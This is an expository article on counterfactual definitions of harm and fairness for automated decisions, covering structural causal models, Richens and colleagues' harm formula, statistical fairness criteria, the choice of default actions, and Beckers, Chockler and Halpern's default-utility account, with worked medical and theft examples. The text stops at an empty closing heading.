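# Counterfactual definitions of harm and fairness as constraints on AI decisions

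## What can a counterfactual say that outcome statistics cannot?

Counterfactual definitions of harm and fairness are proposed rules for automated decisions, such as which drug to recommend or which loan to grant. Both compare what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person had one thing been different. A decision harmed someone if some default action, such as giving no treatment, would have left them better off. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute, such as race or sex, been different.

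The usual alternatives to counterfactual definitions use only outcome statistics, such as how many patients recover under each treatment or how many applicants in each group get a loan. These statistics are easier to collect, and a rule based on them is easier to check. The dispute is over whether a rule for AI decisions should also consider what would otherwise have happened to the individual.

Two imaginary treatments show why someone might want a counterfactual rule. They come from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), the paper that proposed the definition of harm. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is the same, but treatment 2 kills some people who would have lived without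 it, and treatment 1 never does. Richens and colleagues claim that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, though they give little evidence for this. An AI system that chooses by survival rate would rank the two treatments equally.

### Models, interventions and potential outcomes

Any claim about what would have happened depends on an account of how the outcome came about. The standard formal account is a structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it with four parts: the observed variables, the unobserved background factors, a function for each observed variable that gives its value from its direct causes and its background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. All the randomness is in the background factors, so once their values are fixed, the functions determine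 everything else, provided no variable causes itself through a loop. In many applications the background factors represent the individual, such as a particular patient and everything unmeasured about them.

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a job-training program as their running example. Write $L$ for a person's education and motivation, $X$ for whether they enroll, $Y$ for whether they later find work, and $U_L, U_X, U_Y$ for the background factors. Then

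$$L = f_L(U_L), \qquad X = f_X(L, U_X), \qquad Y = f_Y(L, X, U_Y).$$

An intervention replaces one of these equations with a constant and leaves the others alone. Enrolling everybody means replacing the equation for $X$ with $X = 1$, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as $do(X=1)$. This is different from looking at the people who happened to enroll, who were probably more motivated to begin with. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. The reading is good evidence about the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge and forcing it to zero doesn't change that pressure.

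The assumption that an intervention leaves the other equations unchanged can fail. Wang and colleagues point out that giving a treatment may change how patients behave or report their symptoms, and then the old equation for the outcome no longer applies.

The same model yields potential outcomes, the outcomes an individual would have under each action. The potential outcome under action $x$ is $Y(x) = f_Y(L, x, U_Y)$, where the action is set to $x$ and the person's own characteristics $L$ and background factors $U_Y$ stay the same. For someone who enrolled, we can observe $Y(1)$ but never $Y(0)$, so we cannot directly observe the individual effect $Y(1) - Y(0)$. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

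A randomized trial can measure the average effect. The treated group gives the average of $Y(1)$, and the control group gives the average of $Y(0)$. The difference between these averages equals the average of the individual differences. Without a trial, an analyst can estimate the same number from ordinary records if $L$ captures every common cause of enrolling and finding work, and if some people enroll and others don't at each level of $L$. The analyst then compares enrolled and unenrolled people within each level and averages the results.

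Questions about what an action does across a population are interventional. Counterfactual questions are about a case that has already turned out some way. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes interventional questions as typically prospective and counterfactual ones as typically retrospective. The two can have very different answers, as in a bet that Wang and colleagues borrow from an earlier textbook. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip, and you call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads instead of tails has no effect on your winnings. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have made you $10,000 richer.

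### Computing a counterfactual

Given a full structural causal model, we can compute a counterfactual in three steps, which go back to Pearl and are described by Kaddour and colleagues. The first step, abduction, infers the background factors from what actually happened, giving a probability distribution if several values fit. The second, action, replaces the equation for the variable in question with the hypothetical value. The third, prediction, runs the altered equations forward with the inferred background factors. Reusing these factors keeps the answer about the same individual, whereas an interventional prediction would draw new ones from the whole population.

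Two models share a hidden fair coin $U$, an action $X$ that someone picks by a separate fair toss, and an outcome $Y$. In model 1, $Y = U$, so the action makes no difference to anyone. In model 2, $Y = X \text{ xor } U$, where xor gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. The outcome therefore equals $U$ under $X = 0$ and $1 - U$ under $X = 1$. In both models, $Y = 1$ half the time under either action.

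Suppose the action was $X = 1$ and the outcome was $Y = 0$. What would the outcome have been under $X = 0$?

| Step | Model 1: Y = U | Model 2: Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|
| Abduction: which U fits X = 1 and Y = 0? | U = 0 | U = 1 |
| Action: set X to 0 | Y = U | Y = 0 xor U |
| Prediction: recompute Y with that U | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |

Let $X = 1$ mean that a patient takes a treatment and $Y = 1$ that the patient survives. If a patient took the treatment and died, model 1 implies that they would have died anyway, while model 2 implies that the treatment killed them.

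Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, proves that this pair of models gives identical distributions under every intervention that fixes $X$, $Y$ or both, so such experiments cannot tell them apart, however many are run or however large they are. The ambiguity grows with the system. If a system contains $m$ independent copies of the pair, each of which could follow either model, $2^m$ combinations fit the same experimental results. Identifying the right one takes about $m$ more bits of information, none of which can come from these experiments.

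Looking at the coin would settle the matter. The answer in the $10,000 bet seems so obvious because the coin is in plain view and everybody knows how the payout works. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contains a version of the bet, credited to Pearl, that describes two mechanisms. In the first, the player wins if the guess matches the coin. In the second, the player wins on heads whatever the guess. The average effect of guessing heads is zero in both games, but the effect on an individual round is always plus or minus one in the first and always zero in the second. In medicine, the equivalent of the coin is whatever makes one patient respond and another not, and usually nobody can look at it.

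Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the coin pair is typical. They sort causal questions into three layers (associations, interventions and counterfactuals), and their Causal Hierarchy Theorem establishes that data from one layer almost never fully determine the answers at the layers above. According to *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022), if we know which variables cause which and there are no hidden common causes, ordinary records are enough to answer interventional questions, but many models typically still match all of this information and imply different counterfactuals. Fairness analysts tend to start with less information, since they usually have records of past decisions and no experiments, as *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) observes.

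Outcome statistics can limit the possible values of a counterfactual quantity even when they do not determine it. If every treated patient recovers, the treatment killed nobody, and less extreme data can still place upper and lower bounds on the quantity. Extra assumptions narrow these bounds further, but some of them presuppose the answer. For example, Wang and colleagues mention monotonicity, the assumption that a treatment moves outcomes in only one direction. An analyst who assumes that a drug never makes anyone worse off has already ruled out the harm under investigation.

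Bareinboim and colleagues cite the statistician Philip Dawid as a sceptic about whether the counterfactual layer is meaningful, and he has developed a theory of causal decisions that avoids unobservable quantities. The coin pair supports his side, because somebody who only ever sees $X$ and $Y$ could never lose a bet by believing the wrong model. But the two models disagree about how the outcome comes about, and people already care about that. Retrospective questions of this type are central to legal and moral reasoning. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) explains that experiments leave them open because nobody can take people who have had a drug and rerun the experiment on them without it. A counterfactual rule therefore requires a claim about mechanism that the data may not support. Whether to accept that requirement depends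 partly on how well rules with weaker assumptions perform.

### The statistical rivals

For harm, the main rival is expected utility. Let $u$ be a number for how good a result is for the person affected, and let $l$ be what the decision-maker knows about them. The expected utility of action $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid x, l] = \sum_y P(y \mid x, l)\, u(x, l, y),$$

the average of $u$ over the outcomes that the action might bring. Richens and colleagues call this a factual objective, since it depends only on the context, the action taken and the outcome that occurred. The average treatment effect, $\mathbb{E}[Y(1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$, is its close relative. When survival is all that matters, the action with the highest expected utility is also the one with the largest effect compared with no treatment, because the comparison subtracts the same number from every option. Treatments 1 and 2 both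 raise survival from 50% to 80%, so both have an effect of 30 percentage points and the tie stands.

The average treatment effect is a statistical criterion, even though it is written in potential outcomes, because computing it doesn't require knowing which $Y(1)$ goes with which $Y(0)$. Two separate groups of patients are enough, and gains and losses cancel in the average. Counterfactual harm sets the gains to zero before averaging, so the pairing matters. In the coin example, the average effect of $X = 1$ compared with $X = 0$ is zero in both models, but nobody loses in model 1, while in model 2 half of all people lose and the other half gain.

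Statistical definitions of fairness compare groups. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, survey these definitions, using $A$ for the protected attribute, $Y$ for the actual outcome (such as whether an applicant would repay a loan) and $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction or decision. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favorable decisions, so that $P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = a)$ is the same for every group $a$. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Among applicants who would repay, the lender must approve the same share in each group, and likewise among those who would not. The idea is that group membership should make no difference to the decision once the true outcome is fixed. Calibration, which Tang and colleagues treat as another name for predictive parity, conditions on the prediction instead of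 the outcome. Among applicants with the same prediction, the same share must repay in each group.

Suppose 60% of the applicants in one group would repay and 40% in the other. A lender who could foresee this perfectly and approved exactly those who would repay would satisfy equalized odds and calibration but fail demographic parity. Tang and colleagues consider this a flaw in demographic parity, at least when the difference between the groups is itself unobjectionable. Calibration, by contrast, tends to result from training a model for accuracy with no fairness constraint, so it is easy to satisfy and requiring it changes little.

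When the base rate, the share of people with a positive outcome, differs between groups, no decision rule can meet two of these three criteria at once, except in special cases such as the lender with perfect foresight. Tang and colleagues credit this result to Kleinberg and colleagues and to Chouldechova, who reached it independently.

Even when base rates are equal and all three criteria hold, they can miss that a decision depended on an applicant's group, because they use only group, decision and outcome. For example, a lender might approve men born on even days of the month and women born on odd days. If men and women repay at the same rate and birthdays are unrelated to repayment, about half of each sex gets a loan and all three criteria approximately hold. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision had their sex been different. An auditor who compared only the group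 rates would pass the rule as fair, while one who sorted the decisions by both birthday and sex would detect the problem.

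## How is harm defined by comparison with a default action?

Richens and colleagues define harm using a numerical version of the counterfactual comparative account from moral philosophy. On this account, an act harms a person if they would have been better off without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off without it. Purshouse (2016), in *A Defence of the Counterfactual Account of Harm*, calls this the dominant theory and credits its best-known version to Joel Feinberg. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* lists Justin Klocksiem and Neil Feit among its more recent defenders.

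The comparison covers everything the act did to the person. Removing a swollen appendix causes pain and leaves a wound, but the patient would have died without the operation, so on this account the surgeon did not harm them overall. The operation still has harmful features, which philosophers call pro tanto harm. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, takes the distinction between overall and pro tanto harm from Ben Bradley.

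### Rival accounts

Harman (2009), in *Harming as Causing Harm*, argues that an act harms someone if it causes them pain, illness, disability, death or some other state that is bad in itself, regardless of what would otherwise have happened. A surgeon therefore harms the patient, but permissibly, because the operation prevents something worse. Harman thinks this explains why surgery is a last resort.

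In Harman's main cases, the act determines who will exist. A woman has a temporary condition that will cause any child she conceives now to be blind. If she waits three months, she will have a sighted child, but a different one. The blind child has a life worth living and would otherwise never have existed, so the counterfactual account implies that the mother did not harm the child. Harman's account implies that she did, because conceiving now caused the blindness.

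Harman's account has more trouble with people who lose something and remain well off. Rabenberg discusses a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars and a genius whom a brain injury leaves with average intelligence. Neither ends up badly off in the relevant respect, but he thinks both suffer harm. He also imagines a magician who replaces someone's lost arm with one that hurts when raised. Having a painful arm is a bad state and the magician caused it, so Harman would have to say that the magician harmed this person. The counterfactual account gives the more natural answer in all three cases.

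Matthew Hanser defines harm in terms of events instead of states. Someone suffers harm when they lose some amount of a basic good, or when something prevents them from gaining it. The genius suffers harm because they lost some intelligence, which is a basic good. Richens and colleagues object that this account cannot attribute a harm to a particular cause, so it would not separate patients killed by their doctors from patients killed by their disease. The objection seems hasty, because *A Simple Analysis of Harm* classes Hanser with Harman among those who think that harming means causing something bad, and a theory of causation could separate the two groups of deaths. But as Richens and colleagues point out, formal theories of causation generally use counterfactuals, so adding one would reintroduce the counterfactual comparison.

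Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, accepts both tests, so that a person suffers harm if they are worse off or badly off. Any test for being badly off makes harm harder to compute in practice, because it requires a threshold below which a state counts as bad. In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004), Harman suggests normal bodily health as the threshold. That works for burns and cancer, but it doesn't settle the case of the billionaire, or of a lottery winner who loses half the jackpot to a thief, which is Richens and colleagues' example. The counterfactual account needs only a measure of how well off the person is in each case.

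Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, answers five objections to the account, two of which matter most for automated decisions. The first is that the account seems to count failures to benefit as harms. If I don't give you a present, you are worse off than if I had, but it would be odd to say that I harmed you. The second concerns preemption, where something else would have done the same damage without the act, so the act leaves the victim no worse off. Klocksiem replies that the right comparison depends on context, as it does for counterfactual statements generally. Failures to benefit are still debated, and Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, in *Doing Harm*, reject Klocksiem's later proposal to distinguish there being harm from somebody having done it.

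Richens and colleagues make this context explicit by comparing an action with a default action, such as a placebo, standard care or doing nothing, which the user of the definition has to specify. They think the question "was this action harmful?" has no general answer without this comparison. Their view is close to that of the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who denies that there are fundamental moral facts of the form "this act harms that person". *Some Acts Really Harm* disputes his denial.

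### The formula

As before, write $x$ for the action, $l$ for the context, $y$ for the outcome and $u$ for the person's utility. The counterfactual harm of an action, given what followed, is

$$h(x, l, y; M) = \sum_{y^*} P\big(Y(\bar{x}) = y^* \mid x, l, y; M\big)\, \max\{0,\ u(\bar{x}, l, y^*) - u(x, l, y)\}.$$

The new symbols are:

- $\bar{x}$, the default action.
- $M$, the structural causal model of the situation, which the definition takes as known.
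- $Y(\bar{x})$, the outcome this person would have had under the default action, and $y^*$, one of the values it might have taken.
- $P(Y(\bar{x}) = y^* \mid x, l, y; M)$, the probability of that value given everything observed. It comes from the three steps of abduction, action and prediction.

The two utilities are how well off the person would have been under the default action, $u(\bar{x}, l, y^*)$, and how well off they actually are, $u(x, l, y)$. The context $l$ is the same in both because it contains only things that the action cannot influence, such as medical history. Both utilities measure the affected person's welfare, and the decision-maker may have a different goal.

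Because of the maximum with zero, cases in which the default would have been no better add nothing to the harm. Suppose that, as far as anyone can tell, the default was equally likely to have left a person 10 units better off or 10 units worse off than the action did. The average difference is zero, but the harm is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$. The benefit $b(x, l, y; M)$, which is also 5 here, has the same formula with the two utilities swapped, so it counts the cases in which the default would have been worse.

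The maximum doesn't prevent a benefit from cancelling a harm within a single case. If a drug saves a patient's life but destroys their hearing, and they would rather be deaf than dead, the formula gives zero harm compared with no treatment because it measures overall harm. Someone who shares Harman's view of surgery would want the lost hearing to count.

### The two treatments

Richens and colleagues give a causal model for the example of the two treatments with equal survival rates. In it, three independent hidden traits determine what happens to each patient. Half of patients are robust, meaning that they would recover untreated. Forty percent are resistant to treatment 1, which has no effect on them, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2, which kills them.

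A patient on treatment 1 survives if they are robust or not resistant, so the survival rate is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. A patient on treatment 2 survives if they are not allergic, so the survival rate is also 0.8. Utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and the default is no treatment. Multiplying the shares gives the sizes of four groups.

| What the treatment does to the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
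|---|---|---|
| Lives, and would have lived untreated | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Lives, but would have died untreated | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Dies, and would have died untreated | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dies, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 0.1 |

The benefit of each treatment is the share of patients it saves, 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. The harm is the share who die because they had the treatment, 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

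These are expectations for a patient about whom the doctor knows nothing more. The formula itself applies once the outcome is known. Suppose a patient has treatment 2 and dies. They must have been allergic, but we can't tell from this whether they were robust, so the probability that they would have lived without the treatment is 0.5, and the harm is 0.5. Writers on causation call this probability the probability of necessity. The patient either would have lived or wouldn't, and 0.5 reflects our ignorance of which. If a test later showed that they were robust, the harm would become 1.

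If a patient survives treatment 2, the harm is 0 because no outcome is better than survival. The harm is also 0 if a patient dies on treatment 1, since that patient cannot have been robust and would have died anyway.

Somebody choosing a treatment doesn't yet know the outcome, so they average the harm over the outcomes that the action might bring:

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid x, l; M] = \sum_y P(y \mid x, l)\, h(x, l, y; M).$$

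For treatment 2 this is $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.1$, as in the table. A family asking whether the drug killed their relative needs to know the harm given that the relative died. A doctor or an AI system choosing a drug can only use the expected harm, and may choose a risky drug that turns out to harm nobody.

### Benefit minus harm

Although the two treatments differ in both benefit and harm, benefit minus harm is 0.3 for each of them. This is also the amount by which each raises survival. Richens and colleagues prove that the match is general:

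$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid x, l] - \mathbb{E}[u \mid \bar{x}, l] = \mathbb{E}[b \mid x, l; M] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid x, l; M].$$

So the gain in expected utility over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. The proof starts from a single pair of outcomes, $y$ under the action and $y^*$ under the default. Let $d = u(x, l, y) - u(\bar{x}, l, y^*)$ be the person's gain from the action. The pair contributes $\max\{0, d\}$ to the benefit and $\max\{0, -d\}$ to the harm. One of these is always zero, and the first minus the second is always $d$. Averaging over all pairs gives

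$$\mathbb{E}[b \mid x, l; M] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid x, l; M] = \sum_{y,\, y^*} P\big(Y(x) = y,\ Y(\bar{x}) = y^* \mid l\big)\,\big[u(x, l, y) - u(\bar{x}, l, y^*)\big].$$

The first utility in the brackets doesn't depend on $y^*$, and the second doesn't depend on $y$. The sum therefore splits into two separate averages:

$$\sum_y P(y \mid x, l)\, u(x, l, y) \; - \; \sum_{y^*} P(y^* \mid \bar{x}, l)\, u(\bar{x}, l, y^*).$$

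These are the expected utilities of the action and the default. The proof assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

An action's expected utility, relative to the default action, is its expected benefit minus its expected harm. A trial can measure this difference without showing how large either one is. If one action has more expected harm than another and its expected benefit is greater by the same amount, the two have equal expected utility, so a system that maximizes expected utility has no reason to prefer the safer one. To address this, Richens and colleagues give harm extra weight in what they call a harm-penalized utility.

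### What the 0.1 depends on

The harm of treatment 1 is zero regardless of how the hidden traits are related, because in this model nobody does worse on it than they would untreated. The harm of treatment 2 is 0.1 only if the allergy is independent of robustness, so that exactly half of the allergic patients would have recovered on their own.

If instead every allergic patient is robust, all of the 20% who die on treatment 2 would have lived without it, so the harm is 0.2 and the benefit is 0.5. If no allergic patient is robust, the harm is 0 and the benefit is 0.3, the same as for treatment 1. The description of the treatments fits both of these cases as well as independence, and benefit minus harm is 0.3 in all three. Independence might well fail in practice. For instance, a vigorous immune system could both protect against the disease and make an allergic reaction more likely, which would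 push the harm above 0.1.

Even if independence holds, a harm of 0.1 may seem low for a drug that kills 20% of the people who take it. Half of these deaths are cases of preemption, in which the disease would have killed the patient anyway, so the drug leaves these patients no worse off than no treatment would. Harman accepts that in preemption one thing can cause another that would have happened regardless, so her account would presumably count all the deaths and put the harm at 0.2. This figure would not depend on how much allergy and robustness overlapped, but someone would still need to know that the drug, not the disease, had caused each death. Richens and colleagues handle preemption with a path-specific version of harm, which counts only the effects along chosen causal paths.

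## Which default should an action be compared with?

Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 when the default is no treatment. A different default can change both this number and the ranking of the treatments. In the model from the previous section, where the three hidden traits are independent, an action's expected harm is the share of patients who die under it but would have lived under the default.

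| What the doctor does | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

The 0.16 for treatment 1 comes from the 20% of patients who die on it because they are resistant and not robust. Of these patients, 80% are not allergic to treatment 2 and would have lived on it, which gives $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. Treatment 1 is the less harmful drug when the default is no treatment, but the more harmful one when the default is treatment 2. The diagonal entries are zero because no action is harmful compared with itself.

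Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default, but they use these patients to show that everyday questions about harm usually imply one. If a patient dies on treatment 1 and someone asks whether the drug harmed them, the natural comparison is with no drug, and the answer is no. If clinical guidelines require treatment 1 and a doctor leaves the patient untreated, the natural comparison is with treatment 1. A patient who died untreated cannot have been robust, and treatment 1 would have saved 60% of such patients, so the harm is 0.6. If a passing stranger with no duty of care leaves the patient untreated, Richens and colleagues take doing nothing as the default, so the harm is zero, although they add that failing to help may still be wrong.

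The doctor and the stranger did the same thing, the patient died in both cases, and the causal model is the same for both. The only difference is that the doctor had a duty of care, which affects the calculation by changing the default.

### What each default assumes

Choosing inaction as the default assumes that people are responsible for what they do to others but not for leaving them as they are. That may be reasonable for strangers, but it has an odd consequence for hospitals. As Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) point out in *Quantifying Harm*, a hospital would harm nobody if it treated no patients.

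It can also be unclear what counts as doing nothing, since people often do several things at once. Daniel Immerman's "Worse than Nothing" account makes inaction the general standard for harm, but Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that it fails because of simultaneous actions. Suppose someone hands you a coffee while standing on your foot. You would have preferred that they do nothing at all, which would have left you with no coffee and no pain, so by this standard handing you the coffee was harmful.

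Using the status quo as the default assumes that people have a claim to what they already have, so it is less neutral than it may seem. It is also ambiguous. For someone with a fatal disease, the status quo could mean staying alive or dying soon, as they will if nobody intervenes. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital where five patients will each die without a different organ, and a healthy passer-by, Billy, whose organs would save all five. Their default is that everybody continues in their current state of health. They conclude that taking Billy's organs harms him and that leaving him alone harms nobody. The second conclusion follows only if the patients' "current state" includes their decline towards death. If their default is staying alive, a hospital that leaves Billy alone lets five people it could have saved fall below that default.

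Standard practice is the natural comparison in a negligence case, where the complaint is that a professional did less than the profession expects. Using it as the default assumes the practice itself is acceptable. Suppose the guidelines recommend treatment 2, a doctor follows them, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues would make giving no treatment the default here, because the question is what the drug did, not whether the doctor complied.

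People may also disagree about whose practice is the standard for judging an AI system. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, imagine a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall but misses one patient's operable tumor, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what would have happened if a human had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only relevant comparisons are with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy.

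The remaining candidate is what the agent owed the person. This gives the expected verdicts on the doctor and the stranger, and it can take account of promises and customs. For example, Beckers and colleagues think that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. But someone has to decide what people owe one another before measuring any harm, so a developer could not use this definition to work out an AI system's duties. The definition is also circular if one thing we owe others is not to harm them.

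### Omission and preemption

In the standard example of omission, Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, which he would have liked. Let $A = 1$ if she gives them and $Y = 1$ if Bob has them, so that $Y = A$. Compared with giving him the clubs, her decision harmed Bob, but most people would say that she merely failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues take $A = 0$ as the default because Alice has no obligation to give Bob anything. Her action then matches the default, so the harm is zero. If Alice is instead a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the equation is still $Y = A$, but the default is $A = 1$ and the harm is 1.

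Naming a default action also solves some cases of preemption. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. He could have left Batman alone, but if he hadn't sprayed one eye, he would have sprayed both. A simple counterfactual account compares the spraying with what the Joker would otherwise have done, so it implies that he did Batman no harm. If the default action is leaving Batman alone, the spraying counts as harm, because it is compared with something the Joker could have done, even though he wouldn't have done it.

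This doesn't help when somebody else is waiting to do the damage, because the default fixes only the agent's own action. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. Let $a = 1$ if Alice steals them, $e = 1$ if Eve does and $b = 1$ if Bob still has them. Then

$$e = 1 - a, \qquad b = (1 - a)(1 - e).$$

In the actual case, $a = 1$, $e = 0$ and $b = 0$. If we set $a$ to the default of 0, Eve steals the clubs, so $e = 1$ and $b$ is still 0. The formula from the previous section therefore gives zero harm, even though Alice stole the clubs.

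### Path-specific harm

Richens and colleagues deal with the second thief by separating two routes from Alice's action to Bob's loss: she takes the clubs, and she stops Eve from taking them. Path-specific harm counts only the routes the analyst selects. To compute it, we set the action to its default, but any variable at the end of an excluded arrow responds as if the action had not changed. Here we exclude the arrow from Alice to Eve, so Eve's variable keeps its actual value, $e = 0$. With $a = 0$, Bob then has his clubs, and the harm is 1.

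In general, let $g$ be the set of arrows that the analyst keeps, and let $Y_g(\bar{x})$ be the outcome under the default when only those arrows carry the change. The path-specific harm is

$$h_g(x, l, y; M) = \sum_{y^*} P\big(Y_g(\bar{x}) = y^* \mid x, l, y; M\big)\, \max\{0,\ u(\bar{x}, l, y^*) - u(x, l, y)\}.$$

The only change from the earlier formula is the subscript $g$. When $g$ contains every arrow, the result is the total harm. When it contains only the arrow from the action to the outcome, Richens and colleagues call the result the direct harm.

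Researchers make the same choice when they measure treatment effects. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, trial patients who don't receive the treatment get extra care instead. The treatment's total benefit is how much better treated patients do than those who get the extra care. Anyone who wants to know how good the drug itself is would exclude the part of the effect that comes from the extra care.

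Excluding a route can also change the harm of treatment 2, whose total harm is 0.1. Suppose we add a variable for whether the disease kills the patient and hold it at its actual value. The drug killed the allergic 20% of patients, so for them this value is "no". They all survive under the default, which raises the harm to 0.2.

### When the action prevents something worse

Richens and colleagues describe two cases that have identical equations, but the verdicts seem to differ. In the first, two thieves, Alice and Eve, are following Bob, who has $2. Alice sees that Eve is about to take both dollars, so she takes one first. The theft makes Bob alert, and Eve gives up. In the second, Eve has captured Bob and is going to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, so she shoots Bob to give him a quick death.

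Let $e = 1$ if Eve is present, $a = 1$ if Alice acts, $r = 1$ if Eve carries out her plan, and $y$ be how well things go for Bob. In both cases

$$a = e, \qquad r = e(1 - a), \qquad y = a + 2(1 - a)(1 - r).$$

| | What happened | Alice does nothing and Eve responds | Alice does nothing and Eve still holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theft | Bob has $1 | Bob has $0 | Bob has $2 |
| The shooting | Quick death | Death by torture | Bob lives |
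| Value of y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Harm done by Alice | | 0 (total) | 1 (direct) |

Intuitively, Alice harmed Bob by stealing from him, but Carlson, Johansson and Risberg think that she did not harm him by shooting him. The two cases have the same causal model, so no rule based only on that model can give both verdicts. Richens and colleagues conclude that we should ask about direct harm in the theft case and total harm in the shooting case. They also accept that direct harm is the right measure of whether shooting someone is harmful in itself.

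They justify using total harm in the second case by saying that Alice fired precisely because of the effect on Eve. But the equations don't include her motive. If Alice had taken the dollar only to protect Bob's other dollar, many people would probably judge the theft more like the shooting, even though the equations would again be the same. So someone has to choose the paths for each case, using moral information that the model leaves out.

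### A default utility instead of a default action

Beckers and colleagues propose a definition that compares the outcome with a default utility $d$, a level of welfare that the person could reasonably expect. The definition uses a theory of causation developed by co-author Joseph Halpern and doesn't require a choice of paths.

The theory extends the ordinary but-for test, on which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern's version allows us to hold other variables at their actual values while we change the action. Write $Y(x', w)$ for the outcome under an alternative action $x'$ when some set of variables $W$ keeps its actual values $w$. Action $x$ rather than $x'$ caused outcome $y$ rather than $y'$ if three conditions hold:

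- **AC1.** Both $x$ and $y$ actually happened.
- **AC2.** For some set $W$, which may be empty, $Y(x', w) = y'$, and $y'$ is different from $y$.
- **AC3.** No part of $x$ would meet these conditions by itself. This matters only when $x$ combines several events.

The action harmed the person if two further conditions hold:

- **H1.** The person ended up below the default, so $u(y) < d$.
- **H2.** For some alternative $x'$, the action $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $y$ rather than some better outcome $y'$, with $u(y') > u(y)$.

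Beckers and colleagues call the harm strict if, in addition, the alternative would not have turned out worse with nothing held fixed:

- **H3.** $u(y) \le u(Y(x'))$.

When Alice keeps her own golf clubs, H2 holds because her decision caused Bob not to have them. But if the default is that Bob doesn't have the clubs, H1 fails, so she doesn't harm him. In the second-thief case, the default is that Bob has his clubs. Holding Eve's actual behavior fixed satisfies AC2, so Alice harmed him.

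Their main example for AI is an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead. Its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds' warning to take over, but the car will hit the other one in 8. It steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, the crash would have injured him much more severely. Suppose the utility is 1 for no injury, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 0 for the crash, and the default utility is 1. If we hold fixed the fact that Bob's car did not hit the other one, he would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve harmed him. The harm was not strict, because doing nothing would have led to the crash. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the harm was justified.

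Bob replies that if the car had alerted him anyway, he could have steered around the obstacle. If he is right about his driving and the model includes this third option, the harm was strict. The verdict depends on which options the modeler lists, and the manufacturer had restricted the car to two. Richens and colleagues' cases of theft and shooting raise the same difficulty. If the default is the best outcome for Bob, Alice harms him in both cases but neither harm is strict, so someone still has to decide whether harm or strict harm matters, much as Richens and colleagues have to choose between direct and total harm.

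*Quantifying Harm* turns the definition into a number. For an alternative $x'$ that satisfies the causal conditions with better outcome $y'$, the amount of harm is

$$\max\{0,\ \min(d, u(y')) - u(y)\},$$

and the harm of the action is the largest such amount over all alternatives. The minimum prevents anyone from being liable for more than was possible. Suppose the customary tip is $20 and a customer has only $5. If she leaves $1, she harms the waiter by $4 worth of utility, and if she leaves all $5, she does not harm him.

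For the two treatments, Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every alternative. Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients who die on it, because it causes all of those deaths. Treatment 1 harms the 16% who die on it but would have lived on treatment 2. The same reasoning implies that treating nobody would harm the 46% who would die untreated but would have been saved by at least one of the treatments.

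The default utility, like the default action, can determine which option is chosen. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient whose medication keeps them stable at half of full health. Surgery would probably cure the patient but might kill them. If the default is full health, surgery has less expected harm than medication as long as the risk of death is below one half. If the default is the condition the patient is used to, medication does no harm and surgery has some expected harm.

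### The dispute

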